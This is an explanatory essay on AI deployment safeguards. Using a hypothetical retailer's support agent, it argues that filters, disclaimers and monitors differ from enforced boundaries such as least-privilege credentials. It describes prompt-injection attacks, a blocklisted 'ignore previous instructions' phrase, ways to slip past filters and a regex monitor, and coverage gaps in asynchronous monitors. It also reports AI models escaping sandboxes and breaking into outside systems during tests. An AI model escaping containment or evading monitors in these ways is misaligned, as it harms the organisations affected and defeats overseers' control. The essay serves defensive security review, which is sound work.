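# Visible partial safeguards and the scrutiny of missing controls in AI deployments

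## What partial safeguards do and what they leave open

Companies that deploy an AI model usually add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep it from causing harm. Some safeguards are much stronger than others. A filter that blocks certain words only makes a bad outcome less likely, while a database login without permission to open a file prevents the model from using that login to open it, whatever the model writes. This difference became more important as companies moved from chatbots to agents, AI systems that operate other software and can read files, send messages or change records without a person approving each step.

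Someone has to judge whether an AI system is safe, both before and after launch. This reviewer may be an auditor, a red team (people who attack the system to find its weaknesses) or another AI model. People disagree about whether seeing the existing safeguards makes a reviewer less likely to notice a missing one.

A partial safeguard reduces some harmful outcomes but does not enforce a limit on what the system can do. A boundary is a limit enforced by something outside the model, such as a blocked network route or a read-only login. A missing control is a boundary that the deployment's risks require but that is absent or switched off. For example, an agent that only recites opening hours has no database access, so the lack of a limit on that access is not a missing control.

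Industry vocabulary blurs these distinctions, mainly through the word "guardrail". In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski use it for filters around a model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, applies it to anomaly detectors and hard limits on software interfaces. A reviewer who reads that a product "has guardrails" therefore learns little about which controls it has.

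### A customer-support agent

A hypothetical online retailer has a support agent that answers customers in a chat window. The agent looks up orders and changes delivery addresses using a database credential (a login for software) that can read and change every customer's record. The retailer has added a keyword filter that rejects incoming messages containing listed phrases, such as "other customers" and "ignore previous instructions". A disclaimer under the chat box warns that the assistant can make mistakes. A monitor also scans outgoing replies with a regular expression (regex), a pattern that describes text. The regex `[0-9]{16}` matches any sixteen digits in a row, which is the format of the retailer's gift-card numbers. When the monitor finds a match, it emails the security team.

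Anna, a customer, logs in and asks about Daniel, another customer. The table's last column shows what would happen if the retailer replaced the broad credential with a read-limited one, which can read only the logged-in customer's record and can't change anything.

| Anna's request | Keyword filter | Disclaimer | Regex monitor | Read-limited credential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The addresses of "other customers" | Blocks the message | No effect | No reply to scan | Would return only Anna's record |
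| Where her flatmate Daniel's parcel is going | Passes it | No effect | Silent: an address has no sixteen-digit run | Returns nothing for Daniel |
| Send Daniel's parcel to a new address | Passes it | No effect | Silent: the reply only confirms the change | Refuses the change |
| Daniel's gift-card number | Passes it | No effect | Alerts after the reply has gone; silent if the digits come in groups of four | Returns nothing for Daniel |
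| Her own delivery date, which the agent gets wrong | Passes it | May prompt her to check | Silent | Allows it: the record is hers |

The broad credential is a common enough mistake to appear in security guidance. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in an open-source security community's list of risks, describes two similar cases. In one, a tool meant to read data connects to the database with an identity that can also update, insert and delete. In the other, a tool meant to read the current user's documents uses an account that can open every user's documents.

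### Filters

A filter is a rule or classifier that blocks inputs or outputs based on their content. The simplest filters compare text with a list, while those that use more computing power pass it to a second model trained to recognise abuse or attacks. Burt and colleagues, who work at the AI-governance firm Luminos.AI, explain that filters appeal to developers because they can be added without retraining the model, updated separately and reused across products. Because a filter runs every time the system is used, developers tend to choose methods that need little computing power, such as word matching. These filters catch blunt requests but miss harm in ordinary language. For example, Burt and colleagues point out that a system can reveal one user's information to another without using any banned words.

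A longer list of blocked phrases offers limited extra protection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against blocking known bad phrases, since attackers can reword a request endlessly. Each added phrase also blocks legitimate users. The retailer's filter, for example, turns away a shopper who asks whether other customers found the kettle noisy. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the research, missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests both arise because the criteria for what counts as secure are unclear.

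Even a filter that judged text perfectly would be inspecting the chat, whereas Anna's request does its damage when the agent queries the database. *AgentGuardian* (2026) points out that prompt filters do not enforce rules about which tools an agent may use, and *AgentWall* (2026) locates the gap between the model's output and the machine's action. Both papers propose products for that gap, which is a reason for caution about how much they stress it, but their description of where filters sit is uncontroversial.

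For a reviewer, a filter is about the easiest safeguard to confirm. Open the list, type a banned phrase, watch the refusal.

### Disclaimers and instructions

A disclaimer may lead the reader to double-check a delivery date or withhold a password, but it does not change the software. It cannot help Daniel, who is not in the conversation and never sees it. The reviewer verifies that the disclaimer is present by looking at the screen.

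Developers also give the model instructions, such as never to discuss another person's account. A model will often comply, which makes an instruction more useful than a disclaimer, but it is still a partial safeguard. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a CV, and the model acts on them. David C attributes this to the way language models predict the next piece of text from all the text before it, with no built-in separation between the developer's instructions and anyone else's. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. If he is right, developers cannot rely on instructions alone to enforce a limit on what the model does.

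### Monitors

A monitor is a rule, program or person that watches activity and raises alerts, and may also be able to stop that activity. How well it works depends largely on when it runs and on its coverage, the share of the system's activity that it watches.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a far more capable monitor than the retailer's regex. It reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can halt a conversation. But it runs asynchronously alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action. Coverage depends on how a developer's software sends requests to OpenAI. The monitor can stop the agent only if the software uses certain methods of continuing a conversation. Otherwise it does not stop the conversation, but it can send alerts if the developer has set up a channel to receive them. The monitor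 does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, an older interface, though other safety checks still apply. A customer could not tell from the finished product which case applied.

OWASP lists logging and monitoring among the measures that will not prevent excessive agency but can limit the damage. They are still worth having because attackers usually need several tries, and David C notes that failed tool calls can expose an attack early. The retailer's monitor would also miss those calls, because it scans only replies, not the database. A reviewer can check the monitor's pattern, test alert and inbox, and all three may work correctly even though the monitor misses these calls.

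### Boundaries

The database, the operating system or the network enforces a boundary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) includes sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment) and least-privilege access (granting only the permissions a task needs) among the established, deterministic controls available to companies that deploy agents. These controls are deterministic in the sense that clever wording doesn't change what they allow. Even if Anna convinces the model to request Daniel's record, the database checks the credential's permissions and returns nothing for the model to disclose.

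This works only if the login system, not the model, identifies Anna to the database. If the model supplies the customer number, someone could persuade it to supply Daniel's. OWASP therefore recommends that the downstream system decide what to allow, with actions carried out under the user's own identity. One drawback is that Anna can no longer change her own address by chat, so the retailer must build another way to do it or go without.

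Boundaries can also become outdated or cover less than they seem to. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support-ticket agent whose permissions the company checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old permissions, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) considers an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person's approval before anything is sent limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive record and may be able to disclose it another way. The guide's rule is that advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

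Security practitioners have been moving in this direction. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of its latest list of risks, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that excessive agency now ranks third and is the risk on which expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly.

A reviewer confirms a boundary by reading the permissions and then attempting the forbidden action. OpenAI advises testing plausible ways around the control as well as the intended path.

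### Why an absent control leaves nothing to inspect

The retailer's filter has a list, a settings page and a log of refusals, but nothing similar shows that the credential lacks a limit. Every ordinary lookup succeeds, and Anna's question about her own order gets the same answer under the broad credential as under the narrow one. The difference shows only when a request that should fail succeeds. Even then, the database log would reveal little, because the lookup of Daniel's address would appear as one more query by the support agent. In another of its scenarios, about a procurement agent, the Australian Signals Directorate likewise notes that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late.

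Controls with incomplete coverage pose the same difficulty, as measurements in *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) show. The study ran a script of fifteen agent actions through several arrangements of commercial and open-source controls. It compared each control's own records with those of a sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which registers what the machine actually did. One arrangement combined the agent software's permission checks with a gateway, a checkpoint for traffic to outside tools. All seven tool calls received a policy decision, but the other eight actions, which included direct network connections, file writes and access to credentials, took effect without one. Those eight left no trace in the controls' records, so someone reading only those records would have seen seven actions, all of them checked.

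The experiment's script exercised only four of the fifteen routes to action that Toyoda and colleagues identified. An action counted as "checked" if it reached a checkpoint, whether or not the control decided correctly. The experiment also measured software, not the people who review it. Still, it shows that a control's records can look complete even when more than half of the actions bypassed it. To find the gap, a reviewer needs a second source of evidence, or an idea of what should be there, based on what the agent can reach.

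### False assurance, risk compensation and defence in depth

False assurance is having more confidence in a system's safety than its safeguards justify. The retailer's security chief has false assurance if she believes the filter protects customer records when she approves the agent. Burt and colleagues refer to this problem when they write that a company relying on guardrails alone may be "managing appearances" rather than risk.

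Risk compensation is taking less care because one feels better protected. For example, an engineer might leave the credential broad because the filter is there, when they would otherwise have narrowed it. False assurance is a belief that one is better protected than one is, and it doesn't always lead to risk compensation. A reviewer may overrate the filter and still test the database thoroughly out of habit.

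Defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one failure does not cause harm, is standard advice. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends multiple, overlapping layers. But extra layers help only if they fail on different occasions. The retailer can truthfully report three safeguards, yet Anna's polite question about a parcel gets past all of them because none covers the database. Toyoda and colleagues found a similar limit in the controls they studied. Combining those that sit above the kernel let a reviewer inspect more detail about each checked action, but five of the fifteen routes stayed open in every combination.

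### What the dispute is about

Arguments about visible safeguards tend to run three questions together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

An experiment could test whether a visible safeguard makes reviewers in general search less for missing controls. It would give similar reviewers the same deployment with the same over-broad credential, show only half of them the deployment's filter, and count how many in each group find the credential. No published study appears to have done this for AI systems, so most of the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields.

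A data leak at a company with a filter but no access limit may have happened because the visible filter led reviewers to search less for missing controls. The leak is equally consistent with nobody having reviewed the system, or with a manager having ignored a problem that a reviewer reported. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of what the reviewers examined and why they stopped.

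A filter that distracts reviewers could still be worth having if it prevents more harm than the distraction causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers find and fix the credential in 60 of 100 deployments when there is no filter, and in 50 when there is one. The filter then leaves 50 deployments exposed instead of 40. If it stops 30 per cent of the leaks in those 50, the remaining harm equals that of 35 exposed deployments without a filter, which is less than the original 40. If it stops only 10 per cent, the remaining harm equals that of 45, and customers would have been safer without the filter.

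Some people argue that visible safeguards cut short the search for missing controls, because reviewers take them as a sign that someone has already dealt with the risk. Others reply that imperfect safeguards prevent real harm, that competent reviewers know the safeguards' limits, and that the fear is overstated. Still others blame audit formats and incentives. They argue that reviewers check what the form lists and what the client pays for, and would have missed the retailer's credential whether or not a filter was visible.

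## The view that visible safeguards make reviewers search less

The fear that a visible safeguard can leave people worse protected is much older than AI agents. The security writer Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theatre" in 2003. His *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines it as measures that make people feel safe but don't protect them any better. One of his examples is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the September 2001 attacks.

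A keyword filter does stop some messages, so it isn't theatre in this sense, but Schneier's account of why people misjudge how well protected they are still applies to AI. He argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (2008) that people mostly make security decisions according to how secure they feel. The feeling matches reality when they have seen enough successes and failures to learn from and emotion doesn't get in the way. Buyers soon learn from crime rates whether a new burglar alarm works, but they can't learn whether a national antiterrorism system works if there were no attacks before or after it was introduced.

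The retailer's broad credential is more like the antiterrorism system, because the support agent answers ordinary questions correctly with or without the limit. The security chief therefore learns very little about the limit from six months without an incident.

Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defends the electronic ankle tags that hospitals put on newborn babies. By his figures, a baby has a 1-in-375,000 chance of being abducted, so the tags mainly bring parents' fear down to a level that fits the facts. The feeling of security becomes a problem when people feel safer than they are. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of a talk he gave, an audience member warns that people keep feeling safe even after the real situation gets worse. This could easily happen if the retailer later lets its AI agent issue refunds, because the filter and the disclaimer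 will look the same as before.

### Why catching most attacks is not enough

The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", makes the best-known argument against relying on AI filters. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An attacker can plant instructions that make such an agent send them the data. Vendors claim that their guardrail products catch "95% of attacks" or similar, but he writes that in web application security 95% "is very much a failing grade". A few months later, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, he said the same of 99%, since an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through.

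Arithmetic supports Willison's view. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, an attacker would have more than a 50% chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. At 1%, it would take 69 attempts, which is not many for an automated attack. Willison recommends removing one of the three capabilities, usually the ability to send data out.

This shows that a filter can't replace a boundary, but it doesn't show that having a filter stops people from looking for a boundary. Other practitioners come closer to the second claim. Burt and colleagues write that developers under time pressure often treat guardrails as "the primary safety mechanism, not a backup". Schulhoff, who organised the large prompt-injection competition HackAPrompt, writes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that guardrails "likely make you overconfident in your security posture". David Brauchler and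 his colleagues at the security-testing firm NCC Group examined dozens of AI applications. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (2025), he reports that many developers consider guardrails a first-order security control and inadvertently let users gain privileges they shouldn't have.

These people have seen many real systems, and their accounts agree. But they also have a commercial interest, since they sell governance software, training courses and security tests respectively. And a tester who finds an overly broad credential in a finished product usually can't tell whether an earlier reviewer stopped looking because of the filter. The case for the view therefore depends heavily on whether there is a plausible way for a filter to have that effect, and there are at least four.

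### The filter as a sign of a careful team

A reviewer who sees a filter may reason that a team careful enough to add it probably also limited the database login. Some invented numbers show when this inference is reasonable.

Suppose 30 of every 100 deployments like the retailer's lack a boundary they need. Searching for a gap takes the reviewer 5 units of effort. If there is a gap, she has a 0.8 chance of finding it, and finding it prevents 30 units of harm. Before she looks at the safeguards, she can expect a search to prevent 0.30 × 0.8 × 30 = 7.2 units of harm. That is more than the 5 units of effort it takes, so she should search.

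Now she notices the filter. She believes that filters appear in 80% of deployments that have the boundary and 40% of those that lack it, which is 56 of the 70 sound deployments and 12 of the 30 unsound ones. Of the 68 deployments with a filter, 12 lack the boundary, so the chance of a gap has fallen from 0.30 to 0.176. A search is now worth only 4.2 units, so she stops. The table compares her belief with two alternatives.

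| Filters where the boundary exists | Filters where it is missing | Chance of a gap, given a filter | Value of a search | Best choice at a cost of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 40% | 0.176 | 4.2 | Stop |
| 60% | 60% | 0.30 | 7.2 | Search |
| 60% | 90% | 0.39 | 9.4 | Search |

Stopping the search is rational if filters and boundaries tend to occur together. The reviewer makes a mistake only if she has misjudged how the two are related. If filters are equally common in both groups, she has given up a net gain of 2.2 units by not searching. If teams tend to install filters in place of boundaries, as in the last row, she has given up 4.4 units, and the filter should have made her more suspicious.

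The inference from seeing the filter also changes her decision only when searching was already a close call, which with these numbers means that finding a gap would save between about 21 and 35 units. Below that range she wouldn't have searched anyway, and above it she should search despite the filter. So the inference can't justify skipping the credential check on a system where a leak would be a disaster, though a reviewer who underestimates the damage might still skip it.

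Nobody seems to have measured which row is closest to the truth. Burt and colleagues note that most off-the-shelf models, such as Claude and Gemini, come with guardrails. A filter that came with the model is almost no evidence about the team that deployed it, which supports the middle row. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* reports something closer to the last row: many organisations conflate content filtering with secure design, and the company's testers regularly find serious vulnerabilities as a result.

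*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what companies publish about 30 prominent agents, gives a rough check. Of the 13 enterprise agents, 7 had documented options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandboxing or containment. But the survey found information on all eight of its safety topics for Anthropic's Claude Code, and on only one of the eight for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. This is weak evidence that some companies are more careful in general, as the reviewer in the first row assumes. However, companies may have undocumented boundaries, and the survey doesn't report how common filters are among agents with and without a boundary, which the calculation requires.

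Better evidence that the filter is running doesn't help with this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how a developer can prove that a specific open-source guardrail ran. The paper warns that the guardrail can still make mistakes, and that a malicious developer could trick it and keep misleading users while displaying a valid proof. The proof makes a reviewer more certain that there is a filter, but she still has to know how often filters and boundaries occur together. Website trust seals raise the same problem.

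### Finding something and stopping

Radiologists have long known that after finding one abnormality in a scan, they are more likely to miss another. They call this "satisfaction of search", because the original explanation was that the first find satisfies them and they stop looking.

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested that explanation by asking 60 people without medical training to look for faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Each photograph held up to two faces, and the participants had half an hour for 60 photographs. Participants found 58.3% of the hard-to-see faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of those that appeared with an easy one. When they missed a hard face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds on average if it was the only one there, but for 12.8 seconds if they had already found an easy one. Participants who kept looking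 for longer after a first find tended to show a smaller drop in detection.

Results from earlier studies conflict on whether people stop searching early. The review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* describes the first test of the idea, in which radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. Other proposed explanations are that the first find uses up attention or leads people to look for more things of the same kind.

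The closest match in an AI review is a red team that gets past the filter. A tester rewords "other customers", the agent answers, and the tester reports this as the finding. The retailer adds the new phrase to its list but leaves the credential as broad as before. Schulhoff argues that automated attack tools always find prompts that defeat a model, so a red team using them will always have something to report. If the first finding also leads people to look for similar things, the tester will spend the next hour looking for more phrases that get past the filter.

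The experiments with faces and X-rays don't test whether merely seeing a safeguard, without finding any fault, satisfies a reviewer in the same way, so claiming that it does is a bigger step.

### "Does the filter work?" instead of "What can the agent reach?"

A filter also raises a question that reviewers can easily answer with a number, as in the recent debate over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans. In this mode a classifier, not the user, decides whether the agent may take an action.

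Willison (2026) relays the company's evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In a test with 1,053 paid developers, one permission request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. A separate firm made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded.

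Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but he wanted more independent confirmation and said he would keep looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that Rehberger said got past the safeguard 80% of the time. Willison agreed with Rehberger that if there is any risk of drawing an attacker's attention, an agent is safe only in a sandbox.

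All of these percentages measure whether the filter works. They are useful, but they don't show which files and passwords the agent can read on a particular company's machines, and that access determines how much an attacker gains from a successful attempt. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) makes the same point about design, arguing that filtering alone usually can't make an agent safe if the agent has broad access to tools and a poorly defined scope. Schulhoff tells companies to test the connection between the model and their other software, because most of the prompt-injection vulnerabilities he sees come from ordinary mistakes such as loose data permissions.

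Burt and colleagues want governance teams to go beyond asking "Do you have them?" about guardrails. But some of the questions they suggest, such as how consistent the guardrails are and what evidence shows that they work, are still about the filter. The team would be more likely to find out about the retailer's credential by asking which risks the guardrails don't cover, or by requesting documentation of other controls. Psychologists have used fault trees and checklists to test whether people notice what a list of questions leaves out, but they haven't tested this with AI deployments.

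### A record that lists the risk as handled

Reviewers often start from documents that someone else wrote. If the retailer's risk register lists disclosure of customer data as "mitigated by message filter", the next reviewer may move on to a risk that is still open. This can happen even if she has no opinion about how careful the team is.

A similar concern arose in the payment-card industry over web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website. From mid-2008, the industry's security standard required companies either to have their web applications' code reviewed for common vulnerabilities or to put such a firewall in front of them. Ivan Ristic (2008), in *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls*, worried that most companies would buy the firewall and avoid a long and expensive review, when they should do both. The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance on the standard,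 *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008), said that doing both would be ideal but accepted either one because of the cost. It also said that a firewall did not remove the need to develop software securely. A company could still record the requirement as met without anyone having looked for flaws in the application itself.

In his slides, Brauchler says that these firewalls became the "first (and often only) line of defense" for websites, and that the industry has approached AI in the same way. He doesn't say how often this happened, and Ristic was making a forecast. Together they show that a filter can formally replace an inspection, but not how often this misled reviewers.

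Dykstra (2026) explains in *Accountable partial understanding* that a passing test is evidence only about the behaviour it exercises, and that people go wrong when they treat it as evidence of something broader. The retailer's log of blocked messages, for instance, is good evidence only that the filter blocks messages. Dykstra adds that a well-written explanation may cause a reviewer to overlook missing evidence, a growing problem now that AI systems write many of the summaries. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

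Organisations may also want their record to look complete. *Entries Tagged "security theater"* quotes a paper by Schneier and John Kelsey about institutions that need to show regulators, customers or a jury that "they did all that could be done". A filter is useful for this even if nobody at the company believes it works.

### Would a skilled reviewer be misled?

One objection is that competent security reviewers know a keyword filter is not an access control and would check the credential first. In the calculation, a reviewer who knows that most models come with filters will treat them as equally common in sound and unsound deployments, so seeing one will not change the reviewer's estimate of whether a deployment is sound. Willison, Schulhoff and Brauchler are skilled people who looked beyond the filter.

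But reviewers with security experience may still lack the relevant kind. David C has noticed that many colleagues who know web security well assume that prompt injection is conceptually similar to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with the right coding technique, but he doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally reliable fix. A reviewer who expects such a fix could easily mistake a filter for one.

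People also don't always act on what they know. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) examined how staff in security operations centres, which watch for attacks, think about using language models. Nearly all of them suggested having the model look up documents before answering, to protect against false answers and over-reliance on the model, but only one reported doing so. A lack of money or time may explain this gap, and because it concerns deploying safeguards, it is only indirect evidence about reviewing them.

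Hollingworth and colleagues also ran their experiment with 18 radiologists, whose detection of the hard faces fell from 68.5% to 50.0% when an easy one was present. The sample was less than half the size the researchers had calculated they needed, and finding faces in a forest differs from finding tumours. Still, *Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the image systematically before concentrating on the main finding. For the retailer's agent, that would mean listing everything the credential can read and change before opening the filter's settings page.

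## The view that imperfect safeguards help and the fear is overstated

The retailer's keyword filter stops Anna's bluntest request, for the addresses of "other customers". Without the filter, that request would reach an agent that can read every customer's record. Anyone who wants to remove a weak safeguard because it might make reviewers less vigilant has to weigh a foreseeable loss of protection like this one against an effect that nobody has measured in AI reviews.

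### Why a reviewer may not behave like a driver

The idea that protection makes people careless, known as risk compensation, comes largely from road safety. In a 2000 lecture, the traffic-safety researcher James Hedlund reviewed the evidence for it. He thought it happened with some measures and not others, and proposed four conditions for it. As Vrolix (2006) describes them in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, people must notice the measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and be free to change it. As a rule of thumb, Hedlund doesn't expect people to compensate if any of these conditions is missing.

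A reviewer notices the filter, since checking it is part of the job. Vrolix also reports that Elvik, another road-safety researcher, suggested people adapt more to measures that make an accident less likely than to measures that make it less severe. A filter makes a leak less likely, so this too counts against the view that the fear is overstated.

It is less clear that the filter affects the reviewer. A driver immediately feels how better brakes change a car's handling. The filter doesn't make the reviewer's work easier or protect the reviewer, since Daniel is the one harmed if the agent leaks his address. It can change the reviewer's estimate of the risk, which Hedlund also counts as an effect, but that estimate should change very little if the reviewer knows how easily a customer can reword a banned phrase.

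Motive is the hardest condition to judge. Better brakes let a driver go faster, which saves time and may be fun. A reviewer gets neither benefit from a riskier support agent and may lose clients if it leaks, but skipping the database does save the reviewer time. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* describes drivers who trade their own safety for time saved, whereas the reviewer would be trading Daniel's.

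That difference weakens one of the usual reassurances about risk compensation. In the economic model that Vrolix describes, a driver trades some of the added safety for speed but probably still ends up safer than before, because the driver also wants to stay alive. The reviewer has no such personal reason to keep some of the added safety. Economists would call this moral hazard, which Vrolix defines as having both the incentive and the ability to shift costs onto someone else. An optimist can answer that reviewers want to finish early whether or not there is a filter.

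A reviewer's freedom to stop looking depends on the assignment. A red-teamer with an open brief can stop at any point, but an auditor whose contract requires a list of everything the agent can read has to produce it, however safe the system seems.

Overall, a reviewer meets Hedlund's conditions less fully than a driver with new brakes, so strong compensation is less likely. But the conditions apply to only one of the ways a filter might mislead. A radiologist can miss a second tumour without having any motive to take less care. A reviewer who takes the filter as a sign of a careful team is drawing an inference, which may be right or wrong, and isn't trading safety for some other benefit.

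Direct evidence from computer security wouldn't settle the matter either. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk homeostasis in information security*, found serious obstacles to confirming a strong version of the theory, in which people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a personal target level. Ethical rules prevent researchers from exposing participants to real harm, and people in a simulation may just be trying to win. The theory also requires people to judge their own risk accurately, which few can do with information technology. Renaud and Warkentin treat the effect as unconfirmed in their field, which supports the claim that the fear is unproven, but the same obstacles would also keep researchers from detecting a real effect.

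### When the fear itself does harm

Barry Pless, an emeritus professor of pediatrics and epidemiology at McGill University, argued in a 2016 article that opponents of helmet laws and other strict safety measures use risk compensation as a smokescreen. Pless reasoned that deaths from injuries have fallen for decades, which could not have happened if people offset every safety measure by taking more risks. Pless later apologised in *Correction* (2016) for misquoting a study discussed in the article, but the argument about falling deaths doesn't depend on that study.

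Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, made a similar case about face coverings. Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization had warned that wearing medical masks unnecessarily could create "a false sense of security". Mantzari and colleagues found no good evidence of such an effect for masks, helmets or several medical measures. They concluded that the concept of risk compensation was probably a greater threat to public health than risk compensation itself, because the concept delays measures that could work.

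They trace the concept to opposition to car safety rules, which an early proponent of the concept called "at best useless and at worst counterproductive". *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper about drugs that prevent HIV infection, traces it to a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman and notes that later work proved the study's results wrong. The idea still has some support, since Vrolix cites later road studies which found that changes in drivers' behavior offset part of the safety gains.

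Some people feared that teenagers vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, would feel invincible and become promiscuous. Health authorities rejected this as a reason to withhold the vaccine, and many now offer it to girls of 11 and 12. Renaud and Warkentin point out that the authorities could have decided otherwise, leaving many teenagers at risk of cancer because of an effect that researchers still dispute.

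This is a good argument against removing the retailer's filter, but a weaker reply to the security critics, because they mostly want more protection. Willison, for example, accepts Claude Code's auto mode but wants a sandbox as well. People who opposed the HPV vaccine, by contrast, wanted one safeguard fewer. The retailer can keep its filter and also narrow the credential.

### Why developers want several layers

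AI developers defend imperfect safeguards as parts of a larger system. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says the company can't rely on any single category of safeguard against hacking, because attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge and techniques. OpenAI therefore trains its models to refuse clearly abusive requests, restricts access, limits outgoing network traffic and monitors use. It also hires red teams to try to get past all these defences together.

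One strong reason to keep filters is that the same knowledge can help both attackers and defenders. An explanation of how to exploit a software flaw also helps the person who has to repair it. A company can restrict who may use the model, but once an approved user is logged in, file permissions can't separate harmful explanations from helpful ones, so something has to judge the content. A filter may be the best control available in such cases, unlike at the retailer, where the database could easily block Anna's request.

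Filters can also support one another. In a 2025 document on its safeguards, Anthropic describes classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time and more powerful ones that work offline to identify attacks.

Boundaries such as network isolation can also fail, and a partial safeguard may then be the only protection left. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests, because a test environment that was meant to be offline had internet access. Anthropic had left off its usual classifiers and monitoring to measure what the models could do. It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic is judging a product it sells, but the claim is plausible because those classifiers exist to block hacking.

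A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and blocks the action before it runs. The company also wants testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to state in the prompt what the model may and may not access.

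Even a correctly configured boundary depends on software that may have flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a specially protected browser and used them to escape its sandbox and run commands on the host computer. As models get better at this, relying on a sandbox alone becomes less safe, and a monitor outside it becomes more useful.

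### What a second filter adds

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that an attack gets past both is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, so the second filter stops nine-tenths of the attacks that the first one misses.

Now suppose both filters have the same blind spot, such as polite requests without any banned phrase, and that 5% of attacks fall into it. Each filter still misses 10% of all attacks: the 5% in the blind spot and another 5% elsewhere. Outside the blind spot, each filter therefore misses 5 of every 95 attacks, or about 5.3%. If those other mistakes are independent, the share of all attacks that get past both filters is

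0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%.

The table adds a third filter of the same kind and shows how many random attempts an attacker would need for at least a 50% chance of success.

| Number of filters | Missed, if independent | Attempts needed | Missed, with the shared blind spot | Attempts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 7 | 10% | 7 |
| 2 | 1% | 69 | 5.3% | 13 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 693 | 5.0% | 14 |

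With the shared blind spot, an attacker needs one more attempt after the third filter is added. More filters of this kind cannot bring the attacker's overall success rate below 5%. An attacker who discovers the blind spot will stop choosing attempts at random and succeed every time.

Anthropic's researchers had used one classifier to read what users sent and another to read what the model replied. Neither could judge the exchange as a whole, so attackers found ways to disguise harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes replacing the pair with a single classifier that judges each reply in the context of the message that prompted it. In tests with human attackers, the new design had 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, although it needed more computing power.

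Layers help more when they use different information. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. In testing, the probe and the external classifier each caught things the other missed. Such a pair should come closer to the 1% in the table than two word lists would, though the finding doesn't establish that the two layers' mistakes are fully independent.

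### Why a boundary is different from another filter

The retailer could add a second filter or narrow the credential's permissions. Anna could try to get past a second filter by rewording her question, but rewording would not help her get around the narrower permissions.

Road engineers make a similar distinction. A roadside safety manual cited in *A Primer on Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) lists removing a hazard first and shielding it with barriers or crash cushions fourth. In Daniel's case, narrowing the credential removes the hazard, while another filter adds more shielding.

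A boundary usually fails because someone misconfigured it or the software has a flaw. These causes have little to do with the wording that defeats a filter, so a boundary and a filter are much less likely to fail against the same attack than two filters are. Suppose 100 retailers each have the two flawed filters from the table and receive the same number of attacks. All of them try to narrow the credential, but 2 get the settings wrong.

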